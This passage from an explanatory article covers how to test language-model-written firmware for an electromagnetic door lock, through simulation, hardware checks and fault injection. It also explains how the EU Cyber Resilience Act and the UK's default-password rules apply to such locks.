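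Printed messages are a weak substitute for checking the hardware. Giving models the text their programs printed raised the average pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also tried an older method in which the model adds status messages to its program and uses them to judge the result. Depending on the board, 25% to 38% of the programs this method accepted failed the hardware tests.

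To check the simulation, the researchers loaded 60 programs onto physical boards. All 30 programs that had passed in simulation also worked on the boards, and 29 of the 30 that had failed showed the same fault. This is good agreement for a sample of that size, but with only 30 passing programs tested, up to about 10% of programs that pass in simulation could still fail on a real board.

The simulation and the physical board gave different results in only one case, which involved a compass sensor. According to the manufacturer's datasheet, the sensor's reading stays frozen until the program has read all three axes. The program read only two, so the reading froze in the simulation, which followed the datasheet. The physical board used a compatible copy of the sensor that didn't freeze, so the faulty program appeared to work. Cheap relay boards and keypads may also differ from the parts they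 imitate, so the tester should use the exact parts that will be installed.

Several faults need the physical lock in any case:

- EmbedGym's tests miss a relay that releases the door during start-up.
- A simulated relay doesn't weld its contacts, and its coil doesn't pull down a weak power supply.
- No program test reveals that the steel plate is crooked and the magnet holds at half strength.
- An installer may have connected the exit button to the wrong terminal.

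Checking hardware can be quick. For EmbedGym's own example programs, a person needed an average of 2.6 minutes per task to wire the circuit, load the program and confirm that it worked. Testing a lock takes longer because the tester also has to cause failures.

### Five faults to cause on purpose

In fault injection, the tester sets up the board, relay, magnet and door on a bench and causes one failure at a time. A second microcontroller can cut the power or trigger a reset at an exact moment while a meter records the magnet's current. Until the exit button has passed its test, nobody should be anywhere they would need it to get out.

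To test a power loss while the door is open, the tester enters a valid code, opens the door and cuts the microcontroller's supply two seconds later. The relay turns off and the magnet regains its current, but the door is still open. When power returns, the program should not resume the remaining three seconds of the unlock period or restore the relay's previous state. The door should lock as soon as it closes.

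The same power cut can also damage stored settings, so the tester should repeat it while the controller is saving a new PIN. Afterwards, either the old PIN or the new one should work. If the stored value is unreadable, the controller should refuse every PIN until somebody sets a new one.

**Reset during a command.** A reset may cause trouble only if it arrives in a brief interval, such as between recording a command as used and switching the relay. Suppose that interval lasts 20 milliseconds out of the five seconds during which the door is open. One reset at a random moment has a 0.4% chance of hitting it, and 100 random resets have a 33% chance of hitting it at least once:

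1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

Reaching 95% would take about 750 random resets. If the tester moves the reset forward by 20 milliseconds each time, 250 resets cover the whole five seconds. At ten seconds per attempt, an automatic test would finish in about 42 minutes. After every reset, the magnet should hold, and resending the old command should do nothing.

The tester should check that the keypad responds normally with the network cable unplugged, and again with the network running but the server stopped. Both tests are needed because a program may handle a missing connection well but wait indefinitely for a server's reply. The tester should then leave an old "open" message waiting on the server and restore the connection, which must not open the door.

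**The tester should press the exit button while the program is busy** handling five wrong codes, a flood of network messages or a firmware update. Each press should cut the magnet's current immediately. The tester should hold the button for a minute, then release it and check that the door stays unlocked for as long as the local rules require.

Testers should also restart the controller while holding down the exit button. On an ESP32, if pin GPIO0 is low at reset, the chip starts its bootloader instead of the lock program. If the designer used that pin to detect exit-button presses, someone holding the button down during a restart could keep the lock program from starting. The separate wiring would still let people out, but the keypad wouldn't work.

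The tester should break a door sensor wire, then separately short the sensor's two wires together, doing each test with the door open and again with it closed. Neither fault should release the lock or extend the opening time. A simple door switch closes its contact when the door closes, so if a wire breaks, the program registers an open door. If the two wires touch, it registers a closed door, even when somebody has propped the door open.

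If the door switch gives only two possible readings, the program can't distinguish a damaged wire from a normal door. Two resistors at the switch can fix this. With one 1,000-ohm resistor in series with the switch and another across its contacts, the circuit measures about 1,000 ohms when the door is closed and 2,000 when it is open. A broken wire gives no connection, and a short circuit measures almost zero. The controller can then report the fault, if the requirements include this.

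### Installing in stages

The first installation should be on a door where a failure would only be a nuisance, such as a stationery room with a second entrance. An eight-week trial is long enough for the millisecond counter to return to zero once if nobody restarts the controller. During the trial, someone should compare the log with what people did at the door.

Before the trial starts, the installer should practise returning to the old version of the program. If the new version stores PINs in a different format, the old one may be unable to read them and lock everybody out. A mechanical key or another entrance is useful in case the person repairing the controller is locked out too.

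If the controller accepts a rollback to any older firmware, an intruder who can send updates could reinstall a version with a known flaw. For rollback, the owner should keep only a version that passed the same tests as the new firmware, and the controller should accept firmware only from an authenticated sender.

### Why regenerated code needs a full retest

If someone asks a model to change the opening time and the model rewrites the whole program, the test results for the old version no longer apply. Flood's repeated requests showed that a new version can lack a check that the old one had.

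EmbedGym reports a similar problem after having each model attempt the same tasks from scratch with different levels of feedback. When models could see their program's printed output as well as compiler errors, 7.1% of attempts changed from fail to pass, but 6.1% changed from pass to fail. Zhao and colleagues attribute the new failures to misleading output, though some may be due to chance because each attempt produced a new program.

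Asking for a small edit and comparing the two versions line by line is safer because the reviewer can see whether anything else has changed. Even then, the tester should rerun the full set of tests. A longer function can delay the main loop, and an updated library can change how the program reconnects to the network, and neither fault would appear in the edited line.

Automatic tests make it practical to rerun the full set after a change. In EmbedGym, rerunning all the tests after adapting a task to another board took 16.1 minutes, and the agents' other work took 13.9. For a lock, the tester can store a checksum of the compiled file (a short value calculated from its contents) with the test results. Before installation, anyone can compare it with the checksum of the firmware they are about to load. If the two differ, the test results are for a different file.

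### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Companies that sell locks in Europe will soon be legally required to do much of this work. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected products and lists smart door locks as "important products", under an entry for smart home products. Another entry in the same class covers access control readers, and it might apply to the example door's keypad and controller if a company sold them for offices. *Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/2392* (2025) contains the technical descriptions of the categories, which a manufacturer should check before deciding which entry applies.

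Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. It requires a secure default configuration, protection against unauthorised access and unauthorised changes to commands, essential functions that remain available after an incident, and a record of security-related activity. These requirements overlap with most of those for the example door. The manufacturer must also assess the risks, test the product's security regularly and keep the test reports. The table of tests above could form part of this documentation, although it covers only one door design.

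The Act also requires a list of the product's software components. The list would include a library that the program uses, but probably not a function that a model had reproduced from an old tutorial.

A manufacturer may assess its own smart lock only if it fully applies recognised standards, common specifications or a suitable certification scheme. Otherwise, an independent body must assess whatever they don't cover. The standards are incomplete, with more than 30 still in preparation. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announces a standard, dated 18 November 2026, with general principles for many products, including locks controlled by phone apps.

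DIN's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home products with security functionalities* lists the planned standard for smart door locks as a project that began in Germany in August 2026. If the standard isn't ready in time, lock makers may need an outside assessment even for a simple product. In the meantime, they can use ETSI's *Requirements for Residential Smart Door Locking Devices* (2024) as a checklist. It covers a home lock's software, credentials and mechanical strength, but predates the Act.

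Reporting obligations for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. A manufacturer that learns of an attacker exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These obligations also cover products already on the market.

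These deadlines might not have shortened the 22 months dormakaba took to publish its flaws, because the company knew of no attack. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", whether or not anyone has exploited them. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The UK ban on universal default passwords

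The UK's rule is narrower. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its 2023 regulations have required any password on a consumer product that can connect to a network to be unique to that unit or chosen by the user. Manufacturers may not generate passwords by counting upward from one unit to the next, and may derive them from serial numbers only with an accepted cryptographic method.

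A smart lock shipped with the network password "doorpass" in every unit would break this rule. The example program with settings memory would comply if its random numbers are unpredictable, because each unit generates its own password. The EU Act's list of requirements doesn't mention default passwords, but a password shared by every unit could hardly count as a secure default configuration.

The UK rules cover consumer products, so a controller sold only to businesses may fall outside them. They also don't require a limit on wrong PINs, so a lock can satisfy the password rule and still let an intruder try all 10,000 four-digit codes overnight.

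### Who is responsible for model-written code

Under the European Union's Act, the manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. This applies however the code was written, so a company that sells a lock with firmware generated by a language model is responsible for the lock, just as it would be if it had hired a contractor. Supplying the model doesn't make the supplier the lock's manufacturer. Whether the lock company could recover its losses from that supplier is a separate question of contract and liability law.

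An installer who replaces a commercial lock's firmware with a model-written version and sells the modified lock may also take on a manufacturer's duties. This happens if the new firmware is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects whether the product meets the security requirements or that alters its intended purpose. The installer is then responsible for the part they changed, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security.

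Substantial modification also matters for older product designs, because units sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* introduced guidance in July 2026 that explains the term and includes 67 practical examples covering the Act as a whole. The guidance isn't binding, and a company that regenerates all of a lock's firmware would be wise to get advice before calling the change a minor update.

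The Act covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It doesn't apply to a hobbyist who builds a lock for their own front door or, it seems, to a company that builds one for its own office. Publishing the code as free open source without making money from it doesn't normally count as commercial activity, but selling finished locks to neighbours probably does. A product given away may still be covered, because free supply can be part of a business.

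The exit rules for a building apply to a home-made lock too.
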